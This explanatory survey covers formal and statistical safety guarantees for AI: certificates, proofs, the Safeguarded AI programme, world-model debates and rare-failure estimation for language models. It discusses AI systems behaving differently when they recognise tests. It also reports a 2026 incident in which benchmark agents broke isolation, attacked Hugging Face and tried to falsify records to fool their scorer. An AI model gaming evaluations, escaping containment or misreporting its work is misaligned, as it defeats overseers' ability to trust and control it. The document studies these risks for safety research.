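Their main theorem is about the risk that training produces a dangerous Predictor. They define this as one whose use behind the guardrail would, by the exact posterior's estimate, raise the log-odds of a specified harm above a chosen limit. Group all possible Predictors by their training loss, which measures their distance from the posterior. Let R be the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training, and K the most by which training multiplies that share. Then at every step of training,

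P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ K · R.

If R is one in a billion and K is 1,000, the limit is one in a million. The proof only adds up the groups, so the limit is useful only if K and R are small. Neither can be computed directly in practice.

The argument for a small K is that no training signal favours dangerous Predictors, so training could concentrate on them only by accident. The argument for a small R is that serious harm needs many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a mental-health chatbot that harms 100 users, which requires the guardrail to misjudge 100 critical turns with each user. If 1% of Predictors make any given error and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 errors is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

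That number is meant only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent. Errors can share a cause, as failures on a grid often do. If one flaw makes a Predictor underrate this whole type of conversation, all 10,000 errors happen together, and R could be close to 1%. Researchers could disprove a claimed value of R by finding many dangerous Predictors with similar losses, but failing to find any would not confirm it.

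Bengio and colleagues also give a simpler result that doesn't involve K or R. With enough computation, the Predictor approaches the posterior, and the system is then as safe as one whose guardrail uses the exact posterior. They still have to assume that such a guardrail is safe over a whole deployment, because the small risks of many answers add up.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the work as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The case does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes, or the safety of agents that use the Predictor as a component. LawZero is now working on such agents.

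## What AI-written models and machine-checked proofs add

Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI (GS AI) stress two additions: proofs that a computer can check, and world models, built with the help of AI systems, that would be too large for human teams to write alone. The proofs are only partly new, because ordinary optimization software already supplies evidence that other people can check.

### What a solver already proves

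Suppose the grid operator needs 233 MW of reserve. Plant A charges £10 per megawatt and can supply at most 150 MW, and plant B charges £14. The cheapest plan takes 150 MW from A and 83 MW from B, and it costs £2,662. To prove that no plan is cheaper, multiply the requirement A + B ≥ 233 by 14 and subtract 4 times the limit A ≤ 150. This gives

10A + 14B ≥ 2,662,

and the left-hand side is the cost of the plan. The multipliers 14 and 4 are called a *dual solution*. They form a *certificate*, an object that lets a third party check a claim without redoing the search behind it. Solvers for linear problems find these multipliers as they work. According to *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), the time needed to check them grows only in proportion to the size of the problem's data.

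Multipliers can also prove that a problem has no solution. If plant B could supply only 50 MW, adding the two limits would show that the plants can provide at most 200 MW, which is less than demand. Such a proof is called a Farkas certificate. A solver that stops early can still report an *optimality gap*. If it has found a plan for £2,700 and proved that every plan costs at least £2,600, its plan costs at most £100 more than the cheapest one.

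Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) already uses such certificates for safety claims. For example, the quadratic function behind the 995 MW reserve is a dual solution to the problem of finding the worst distribution, and anyone can check that it works without searching through distributions.

Integer problems need longer certificates. If both plants sell reserve only in blocks of 50 MW, the operator needs at least 4.66 blocks, which rounds up to five. *Verifying Integer Programming Results* (Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy, 2016) introduced VIPR, a format that records a solver's reasoning as a list of simple steps. A step can combine earlier inequalities, round a limit, as in the example, or split the problem into cases, such as a power station being on or off. According to *Safe and Verified Gomory Mixed Integer Cuts in a Rational MIP Framework* (2023), researchers certify each answer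 because the solver's code is too large and complicated to prove correct as a whole.

### Rounding errors

Almost all solvers for integer problems use rounded numbers and allow small violations of the constraints. *State-of-the-art Methods for Pseudo-Boolean Solving with SCIP* (2025) describes a case where the solver SCIP returned a solution to a problem known to have none. The solution missed a constraint by 2, but the numbers involved were in the millions, so the error was within the solver's tolerance of one part in a million.

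An error of that relative size would not matter for a 233 MW reserve, but it could matter for a very small risk level. If a constraint limits a probability to one in a million, and the solver accepts violations of up to one in a million, the true probability could be twice the limit.

*The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon and colleagues, 2025) describes a new mode that solves integer problems with linear constraints exactly and can write a VIPR certificate. Other researchers have formally verified a checker for these certificates, so users don't need to trust SCIP itself. But on a standard set of test problems with a two-hour limit, the exact mode solved 161 runs to optimality, compared with 342 for the ordinary mode, and took roughly ten times as long.

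The certificate also doesn't cover *presolve*, the stage in which the solver simplifies the problem before the main search. An error there could make the claimed lower limit on cost wrong. This matters less if the original constraints already contain the safety requirement, because SCIP separately provides evidence that the final solution satisfies them. But if the solver is searching for the worst distribution, the claimed limit is itself the safety guarantee, so an error in presolve could make that guarantee false.

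Researchers have built checkers for other kinds of solver too. Wood, Zhou and Wu (2023), in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Verifying MILP Certificates*, translate VIPR certificates into formulas for a separate logic solver and prove that the translation is correct. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents build verified checkers so that nobody has to trust the solvers. The researchers extended the logic solver z3 to write a certificate whenever it finds that a set of conditions can't be met. Steps that z3 can't yet justify are marked as holes, which always fail the check.

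### Errors in the model

A certificate shows that the solver's answer is correct for the problem it received, which may differ from the problem the planner meant. One precaution is to check the solver's input. *A Safe Computational Framework for Integer Programming applied to Chvátal's Conjecture* (2018) does this with a program written in the proof assistant Coq. Its subject is a mathematical conjecture, which has an exact statement to compare the input with.

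This problem matters more when AI agents rewrite models to make them easier to solve. If an agent accidentally drops a constraint, the mistake can look like an improvement, because the new model may be faster to solve and appear to have a better solution. *RPX* (Bai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker for such rewrites. The checker accepts a new model only if every permitted solution of either model can be turned into a permitted solution of the other that is at least as good.

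In the simplest example, goods must cross two links in a row, which cost 1 and 2 to open. The agent replaces the two decisions with a single decision about whether to open both, at a cost of 3. This removes the option of opening only one link, but that would just waste money, so the best solution is unaffected and the checker accepts the change.

An AI agent rewrote all 240 problems in a standard benchmark collection, and the checker certified every rewrite, usually in less than a second and never in more than a minute. It also rejected all 12,544 deliberately invalid certificates. But nobody has formally verified the checker, and it only compares one mathematical model with another. Bai and colleagues note that whether a model faithfully translates a description in ordinary language has to be checked separately.

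### What a proof in Lean adds

*Lean* is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A small program called a kernel checks every step of a proof. A Lean proof can cover infinitely many problems, unlike a solver's certificate, which covers one problem with particular numbers. For example, a Lean proof could establish the earlier bound σ²/(σ² + r²) for every reserve r and every distribution with mean 0, whatever its standard deviation σ.

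A Lean proof of the scenario theorem would likewise cover every convex problem and every distribution. It would protect users from mistakes in the mathematics, such as the error that researchers who verified drone missions against sampled weather had to correct in their original bounds. But the proof wouldn't show whether the operator's records meet the theorem's conditions.

AI systems can now produce very difficult proofs in optimization. The set of permitted decisions in a linear problem is a *polyhedron*, a shape with flat faces. The simplex method looks for the best decision by moving along the shape's edges from corner to corner. Warren Hirsch asked whether a shape with n faces in d dimensions always has a path of at most n − d edges between any two corners. In a cube, which has six faces in three dimensions, three edges are always enough.

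Francisco Santos disproved the general claim in 2010. Allamigeon, Canu and Strub (2023), in *A Formal Disproof of the Hirsch Conjecture*, confirmed a counterexample in Coq, which computed its corners, its edges and the largest number of edges needed to get from one corner to another. Santos's disproof left open the weaker *polynomial Hirsch conjecture*, that the number of edges needed never exceeds some polynomial in n and d. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls leading an online collaboration on this conjecture in 2010. OpenAI released a disproof of it, found by AI, on 24 November 2026.

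The mathematician Sophie Huiberts writes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that she had not read the proof but believed the result because it came with a Lean certificate. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) reports a warning from OpenAI's repository that some of its results without a Lean version "could have issues". A machine-checked proof lets people rely on a result before anyone has studied it, which matters more as AI systems produce proofs faster than experts can read them.

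The disproof has little direct use for planners. Huiberts reports that the smallest shape it constructs has 10 to the power 10¹⁹ dimensions, and practical simplex software does not follow edges so strictly. Two other results announced at the same time are closer to this field's methods. One is an algorithm that solves linear problems in a number of arithmetic steps that doesn't depend on how many digits the data have. The other, Kalai reports, efficiently finds the best strategy in certain games of chance between two opponents who both see the whole state. A robust Markov decision process with rectangular uncertainty can be treated as such a game between the planner and the imagined opponent.

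The polynomial Hirsch conjecture takes one sentence to state, so mathematicians can easily confirm that Lean checked the right claim. This would be harder for a safety theorem about a power grid, because its statement would include the entire world model. If that model left out voltage, Lean would still accept a correct proof, but the proof wouldn't rule out blackouts caused by voltage problems on the real grid.

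### How AI might build world models

Building a world model by hand takes a lot of work. According to ARIA, the agency that funds the UK's Safeguarded AI programme, one team in the programme interviewed more than 80 specialists to build a library of pharmaceutical supply chain models. AI systems can already turn plain-language descriptions into optimization models. The programme wants them to help write, combine and revise much larger models, while people concentrate on the assumptions and specifications.

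ARIA's programme thesis of May 2026 proposes a common language for this work. Engineers currently describe physical motion with differential equations, random processes with Markov models and software with other notations. The common language would let them connect these descriptions. It would also handle uncertainty whether or not the probabilities are known. When they are unknown, a modeller can represent the uncertainty with credal sets.

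Suppose a weather model gives a 1–3% chance of a badly wrong forecast. A separate grid model gives a 10–20% chance of a shortage after such a forecast, and shortages have no other cause. Together, the models give a shortage probability between 0.1% and 0.6%. If the weather team later lowers its upper limit to 2%, the combined upper limit falls to 0.4%, and nobody has to recheck the grid model.

The combined limit is valid only if the 20% limit holds no matter why the forecast was wrong. A severe storm can both spoil the forecast and damage power lines, so if the grid team studied only ordinary forecast errors, the true risk may exceed 0.6%. In a good language, the grid team would have to state this condition. A machine could then check that the two models fit together, but not that the condition holds during storms.

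Combining models can also make the result too conservative to be useful. If a calculation multiplies probabilities from ten models, and each model gives an upper limit twice the true value, the combined limit is 1,024 times too high. For a true risk of one in a million, the certified limit would be about one in 1,000. A larger AI-written model may therefore need tighter limits on each part to be useful.

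AI systems could also search for certificates that cover a whole run. Suppose one finds a way to score every state of a system so that

- the starting state scores 1,
- every unsafe state scores at least 100,
- no score is negative, and
- the score never rises on average at the next step, under any distribution the world model allows.

Ville's inequality, which also underlies the Bayesian guardrail, then implies that the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 1%. Finding such a score may be very hard, but checking it requires looking only one step ahead from each state. ARIA hopes that AI systems will train neural networks to act as these scores and that a small trusted program will check the result.

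### The Safeguarded AI programme's change of course

The programme began in 2024 with the more ambitious political aim of building agreement that powerful AI should operate only through verifiable gatekeepers. It planned to do this by showing that advanced AI could be economically useful under mathematical guarantees. According to the 2026 thesis, the programme changed course because AI had advanced faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

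ARIA cancelled the strand that would have developed specialized machine-learning systems, and moved its £18m to the mathematical tools. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models would probably acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. He also argued that a trusted proof kernel is harder for an AI system to cheat than ordinary software tests, because a proof must cover every case.

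The programme is now applying its methods to cybersecurity first. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between critical systems, such as power grids and air traffic control. More complex physical systems, including the energy networks that SAGEflex studies, are to follow as the tools mature. The programme ends in late 2027, which leaves researchers little time to show that its methods work beyond software.

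Software is a good place to start because the program that runs is itself a formal object. HACMS, an earlier US programme, used verified software components that withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a helicopter. Even so, under ARIA's current funding call, teams must state their assumptions about attackers, and a separate team tries to break each verified system. Those attacks can expose unexamined assumptions behind the proof.

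### The dispute over world models

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, doubts that the approach extends much further. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he supports verified software but argues that a world model only replaces the safety problem with the problem of showing that the model matches reality. He would rather study specific threats directly. He also considers the weights of large neural networks far too complex to verify.

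A gatekeeper partly addresses the last objection because it can check a proposed power schedule without analyzing the network that produced it. Similarly, the operator can check the cost proof above without knowing how the solver found the multipliers. The objection still applies when a neural network controls a system continuously and no separate check covers each action.

In his 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues more broadly that verifying software does not prove that a physical system will succeed. Engineers formally verified parts of the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but did not prove that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about 20% of the risk, so perfect software would lower the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

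Dickson thinks biological threats are even harder. Predicting exactly how a new virus affects people would require simulating a human body for years, but a leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. He expects AI to help with proofs, but he doesn't expect it to greatly improve modelling until it is superintelligent, which would be too late for present threats.

Nora Ammann, who now directs the Safeguarded AI programme, replies that a safety model can be a *sound over-approximation* instead of an exact prediction. Such a model allows everything the real system can do, and possibly more. For example, a model that only keeps a temperature below 50 degrees can support a safety proof without predicting the temperature. For viruses, Ammann suggests checking whether any viral protein could help the virus enter a human cell. If none could, nobody would need to simulate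 the body. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

This answers the demand for exact simulation. Operations researchers have long used the same principle, as in the 995 MW reserve. But an over-approximation still has to be sound, and extra caution about known risks doesn't protect against an omitted one. Before the 2025 blackout, a model of Spain's grid could have allowed for very large losses of generation and still missed the danger if it treated voltage as fixed.

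People may have good reason to trust limits that come from physics or engineering. For example, a power station can't suddenly withdraw more power than it was supplying. It is much harder to set a useful limit on how people will respond to persuasive text. Ammann accepts that GS AI is a poor fit for chatbots and for problems that depend on what particular individuals do, and recommends it for areas such as grids and supply chains. The remaining disagreement is therefore mainly about how many important physical systems have models that are both sound and precise enough to be useful.

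Ammann's next defence is *runtime monitoring*, which means switching to a backup system when observations contradict the model. How well this works depends on the error in the model. If the standard deviation of the hourly shortfall rose from 100 to 110 MW, a monitor designed to detect this change would typically need about 475 independent hourly observations, or 20 days, for the evidence to favour it by 100 to 1. That could be soon enough to buy more reserve before a serious shortage.

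A rare fault may give no such warning. In Spain, only 24 seconds passed between the first large disconnection and the loss of the lines to France and Morocco. A monitor would have had to detect the danger within that time, and the backup would have needed a way to lower the voltage. Monitoring is most useful for errors that show up in ordinary data well before they cause harm.

The third defence is to prove safety over short periods. The gatekeeper can check that the backup could still bring the system to safety after the next two steps, instead of verifying everything an AI controller might do in a year. If the check fails, the backup takes over immediately. This makes the prediction much easier, but someone has to prove separately that the backup works from every state that counts as recoverable. The method also needs a safe state to return to. For a drone, that may be landing, but there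 is no such state once an outsider has read a confidential file.

A machine-checked proof can settle whether the two-step check follows from the model and whether the backup works in every modelled state, but not whether the model includes every important danger. The recent AI proofs in optimization therefore weaken doubts about whether anyone could produce the necessary proofs, but do little to resolve Dickson's doubts about modelling. GS AI's proponents would have to answer those by building models of real physical systems and comparing the models' predictions with what happens, including in conditions the modellers did not choose.

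Dickson also asks how a buyer could know that a proof describes the machine in front of them, which ARIA lists among its open problems. A cryptographic signature can tie a proof to one version of a piece of software, but for a DNA synthesizer or a power station, someone would also have to inspect the hardware, and keep inspecting it as parts wear out or are replaced.

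## Applying these guarantees when an AI system chooses the actions

Operations researchers designed these guarantees for decisions that a solver calculates from a stated problem. A capable AI system can search far more widely than a solver. It can also change the conditions it will face, recognise a test, or act in ways the designers left out of their model, and each of these weakens the guarantees more than the wider search does.

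### Searching many candidates

Suppose an AI system writes a million rules for setting the hourly reserve from the weather forecast. The grid operator tests all of them on the same N independent hours and accepts only rules that never fall short. A rule with a violation probability above ε passes with probability at most (1 − ε)^N, which is less than e^(−εN). By Boole's inequality, also called the union bound, the chance that any bad rule passes is at most K · e^(−εN) when there are K rules. Keeping that chance below β takes

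N = ln(K/β) / ε.

With ε at 1% and β at one in a million, the operator needs the following records.

| Rules tested | Independent hours needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,380 |
| 1,000 | 2,070 |
| 1 million | 2,760 |
| 1 trillion | 4,140 |
| Every rule that 1,000 bits can describe | 70,700 |

Choosing among a million rules therefore requires only twice as many hours of records as testing one. The earlier formula could not certify a reserve chosen from a thousand candidates using a year of records, because it applied the same wide margin whatever the observed failure rate. Accepting only rules with no failures in the records allows a much tighter margin.

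The operator has to fix the list of rules before drawing the test hours. An AI system that had seen those hours could write a rule that buys enough reserve in them and none in any others. The last row of the table protects against this because it covers every rule the system could have written in 1,000 bits, and a rule that memorised 70,700 hours would need far more bits than that.

For a neural network with a billion 16-bit weights, or 16 billion bits, the formula requires about a trillion hours of data. The operator would do better to test the finished network on 1,375 hours of data that weren't used in its training. This test is valid regardless of how the system found the rule or whether anyone understands it.

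### Actions that change the test data

A million rules can share the same hours of data only if the choice of rule would not have changed what happened in those hours. Under decision-dependent uncertainty, such as when each rule changes how power producers behave, each rule needs its own 2,760 hours of trial operation, or about 2.8 billion hours in total. A simulator can replay the same random events for every rule, which lets the rules share data again, but the guarantee then holds only for the simulator.

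The operator in the earlier example had one action, buying reserve, and one side effect to consider. An AI agent that can write messages, run programs and spend money has many more actions and side effects, and its designers may not know which actions change the conditions it will later face.

### Systems that can recognise a test

The calculation also assumes that a system behaves the same way in tests as in use. Suppose an AI controller would break its limit in 10% of real hours, but recognises 99% of test hours and stays within the limit during those. Its failure rate in tests is 0.1%, so it has a 25% chance of passing 1,375 tests without a failure, in which case the operator would still report a β of one in a million.

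By the earlier rule for total variation distance, the probability of a violation can be at most η higher in real situations than in tests, where η is the distance between test situations and real ones as the system sees them. We can measure η by how well a detector can tell the two apart. If the detector is given a test situation or a real one with equal probability, the best possible detector identifies which it is with probability 50% + η/2.

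If any program can guess correctly 60% of the time, η is at least 20%, and the tests could miss a violation probability of that size. Keeping this hidden risk to at most one percentage point requires that no program can guess correctly more than 50.5% of the time. Developers can show that their tests are unrealistic by building a program that guesses well, but failing to build one doesn't prove that none exists. The 50.5% limit is harder to meet on long tasks, because an agent that works for hours sees many more clues than one that answers a single question.

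This is a worst case, and a system that can recognise tests may have no tendency to exploit them. But banks had a reason to understate their risk when their capital requirements depended on their own risk reports, and developers may create a similar pressure to exploit tests when they train or select systems for passing them.

### Channels that the model leaves out

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on a cybersecurity benchmark. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared internal service, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, an outside platform for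 sharing AI models.

Many of these agents had impossible tasks, which the benchmark included by mistake. They looked for ways to trick the automatic scorer, and the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked.

Testing agents one at a time could not have measured this risk. Suppose such tests had shown that each agent had a 1% chance of attacking an outside system. If 1,200 agents acted independently, about 12 would attack, and almost never more than 30. But agents that can read each other's messages do not fail independently. METR also found that the group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone.

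If a world model had placed every agent in its own sealed environment, one could have correctly proved within it that no agent would reach another. The proof would have been useless here because the model excluded the failure by assumption, as a grid model with fixed voltage would have done in Spain. A sound over-approximation would have had to treat every service that two agents share as a possible channel between them. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments.

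The incident is also the most direct evidence here of AI systems responding to how people evaluate them. The agents looked for ways to falsify or delete the records of their work because they expected the scorer to read them, although it did not make that check. In about 7% of the records that METR evaluated, the agents had succeeded in some places, on a small scale. Still, if 7% of a test record could be false in the places that matter, counting failures in it could not support a 1% limit.

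METR's figures are approximate. Its data missed a small part of the activity, and the investigators had so much material that they used AI agents for much of the analysis, though they describe these agents as often unreliable.

### A chance constraint on an AI model's outputs

*Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) applies chance constraints directly to AI systems by adding a checking stage between a model and its actions. The model proposes several candidate actions, and a separate classifier labels each one safe or unsafe. The system may use a candidate only if the probability that it is actually unsafe, given its label, is below a chosen threshold. If no candidate qualifies, the system takes a default action, such as braking or refusing to answer.

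The probability is calculated with Bayes' rule from the classifier's error rates, measured on labelled examples, and a prior that the user supplies. Suppose the classifier labels 95% of safe answers and 0.1% of unsafe answers as safe. If 10% of the candidate answers are unsafe, an answer labelled safe has a 0.012% chance of being unsafe. If users start to ask more dangerous questions and half the candidates are unsafe, that chance rises to 0.105%. The system would then exceed a 0.1% threshold, even though the classifier's error rates have not changed.

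Kim and colleagues use the same examples to train the classifier and to measure its errors, which would normally make the errors look too rare. To compensate, they also count an example as an error if a change of size ξ in the classifier's raw output would turn it into one. They prove that a large enough ξ makes the estimate safe, provided that

- the labelled examples cover the situations met in use well enough,
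- similar inputs give the classifier similar outputs,
- the user's prior is right, and
- the default action is safe.

According to an appendix, the ξ used in practice, including in the paper's experiments, may be smaller than the proof requires. The experiments therefore show how well the method works, but its guarantee may not apply to them.

The amount of data required is another obstacle. Their theorem on sample size gives an upper bound on the number of examples needed. The bound is a constant times α^(−2n), where α is the permitted error rate of the classifier and n is the number of measurements it receives. With ten measurements, halving α multiplies the bound by about a million.

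In the main experiment, a simulated robot had to reach a goal without entering hazardous areas. With the strictest thresholds, it had 3 collisions in 10 million actions. A standard method for training safe controllers had 1,000 to 3,000 collisions when it earned similar rewards. Chance cannot explain the difference, since 3 observed collisions are compatible with a true average of at most about 8, at 95% confidence. But the researchers had 10 million labelled examples from the same simulator in which they tested the robot, so it faced little of the distribution shift that a real robot would.

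Another experiment applied the method to a chatbot. A small language model generated 16 candidate answers to each question, and the classifier was trained on about 689,000 labelled examples. The share of unsafe answers stayed below the chosen thresholds. The labels came from another language model, with 7 billion parameters, which earlier researchers had trained on human judgements of harm. The same model also labelled the final answers as safe or unsafe, so if it fails to detect some kind of harm, both the calibration and the test will miss it.

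The chatbot test also seems to have used only 800 questions. Even if none of the answers were unsafe, that would show only that the rate of unsafe answers is below 0.37%, at 95% confidence. That is too few questions to confirm the 0.1% threshold for which the researchers had trained the classifier.

### Estimating rare failures of language models

A system that gives a billion answers a day, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure, fails once a day on average. Developers cannot test for such failures by waiting for them, so several groups have adapted methods for rare events.

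In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from small tests to larger numbers of queries. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so each query has its own probability of producing a harmful answer, even if the first answer is harmless. They measure this probability for a few hundred queries and fit a curve to the ten highest values. They assume that −ln Q(n), where Q(n) is the highest probability expected among n queries, shrinks by the same factor whenever n grows tenfold.

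Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. If Q is this probability, −ln Q falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Reducing it by another third for each further tenfold increase in queries gives a forecast of 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 queries and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000.

When the method used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the tests of worst-query forecasts for misuse, it underestimated the true value 34% of the time. Most of the tests measured the probability of one particular harmful text, which is easy to calculate but misses other wordings of the same information.

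Like the scaled scenario method for rare shortfalls, this method assumes that a pattern in the tail will continue. It gives a forecast without a confidence parameter β. Jones and colleagues also assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, but they note that attackers may adapt their queries to the model.

Other groups use importance sampling, the method described earlier for rare shortfalls. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) make an unsafe version of a language model by altering its internal activity. They sample answers from this version and reweight them by how likely the original model is to give each one. This lets them estimate harm probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

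They also showed that testing each request once can miss most of the requests a model will sometimes answer harmfully. They put 313 harmful requests to one model, Llama-3.1-8B, and it answered 1.6% of them harmfully when asked once. After 10,000 attempts at each request, it had answered 74% of them harmfully at least once. Ordinary rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to another. A language model again judged which answers were harmful.

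*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates much smaller probabilities by training the altered model to make the event more common. The method was tested on more than 300 events with known probabilities, some as low as one in a billion. For one group of events rarer than one in 10 million, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. With 128 samples from a small model, estimates for events this rare were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value in 95% of repeated runs.

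Importance sampling can fail without warning. If a model can cause harm in two ways and the altered version makes only one of them common, most estimates will leave out the other. Yang and colleagues could check for this only because they chose events whose probabilities they could establish independently. Their largest model had about 2.6 billion parameters, and each estimate applies to a single fixed prompt.

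Estimating a probability over many prompts requires specifying how likely each prompt is. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generate prompts from random numbers, using a second language model's representation of words. They then estimate the probability of a rare behaviour in stages, varying the prompts from each stage to find more extreme cases. If 10% of prompts give long answers, 10% of those give longer ones, and 10% of those give extremely long ones, the extreme case has a probability of 0.1%. With as few as 200 queries, they estimated the probability of excessively long answers from models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

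The result depends on which second model generates the prompts, so Eshra and colleagues present their figures as a common standard for comparing models and warn against reading them as failure rates in actual use.

For more common failures, developers can use *risk control*, a family of methods for choosing a setting from labelled examples so that the failure rate stays below a limit with stated confidence. For example, a developer might choose among 100 levels of strictness for a chatbot's filter. With ε at 1% and β at one in a million, the union-bound formula shows that about 1,840 independent conversations are enough to certify any level that lets no harmful answer through in them. Eshra and colleagues cite work from 2025 and 2026 that gives probabilistic guarantees over a specified distribution of prompts or conversations, but they find that this work lacks precision for rare failures.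 Such a guarantee also no longer holds if users begin to send different prompts.

### From solver to system architect

The operations researchers Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Assured Autonomy* that an AI system running a warehouse, hospital or power grid needs more explicit constraints as it gains more freedom to act. They call this the autonomy paradox. They expect operations researchers to supply solvers while people make the decisions, then guardrails that check actions against hard constraints and risk limits once an AI system proposes them. When the system runs the whole operation, operations researchers would become its architects and decide what it may do, which signals should trigger an alarm, and when a person or a cautious backup policy takes over.

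They want designers to test each policy against the worst distribution in an ambiguity set. In their main example, a factory supplies a distribution centre while demand, delivery times and factory capacity all vary. The policy has to minimise the worst-case expected cost, and designers can also limit the worst-case probability of running out of stock in each period. This robust chance constraint applies to each period separately, so the risk over a whole year could be much higher, as with the battery.

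This architecture has much in common with guaranteed-safe AI (GS AI). The ambiguity set performs some of the functions of a world model, the hard constraints resemble a safety specification, and the checking stage resembles a gatekeeper. Both approaches also rely on monitoring and a backup.

In guaranteed-safe AI, a verifier must return a proof or a bound relative to a world model that covers every effect relevant to safety. Dai and colleagues leave verification largely to future research. They advise designers to set the size of the ambiguity set from past periods of stress, much as bank regulators did with stressed VaR. This is practical for a supply chain with years of records, but gives little guidance for an AI system whose actions have no precedent. They say more about organisation, recommending that each alarm have a planned response and a named person responsible for it, and that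 the system log what happened and why.

The article is conceptual and presents no new experiment or numerical guarantee for a working system. The evidence it cites for autonomous supply chains comes from simulations, where the gains depended heavily on constraints such as budget caps that prevented panic ordering.

In discussing hospitals, Dai and colleagues also warn that using one AI model to check another is a weak safeguard because the two often share data and blind spots. This applies to the chatbot experiment, where one model produced both the labels and the final verdict. In their own stress tests, the opponent is nature, an outside attacker or a change in the data. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, however, were trying to defeat their own scorer, and an ambiguity set built from past demand or weather does not describe such an opponent.
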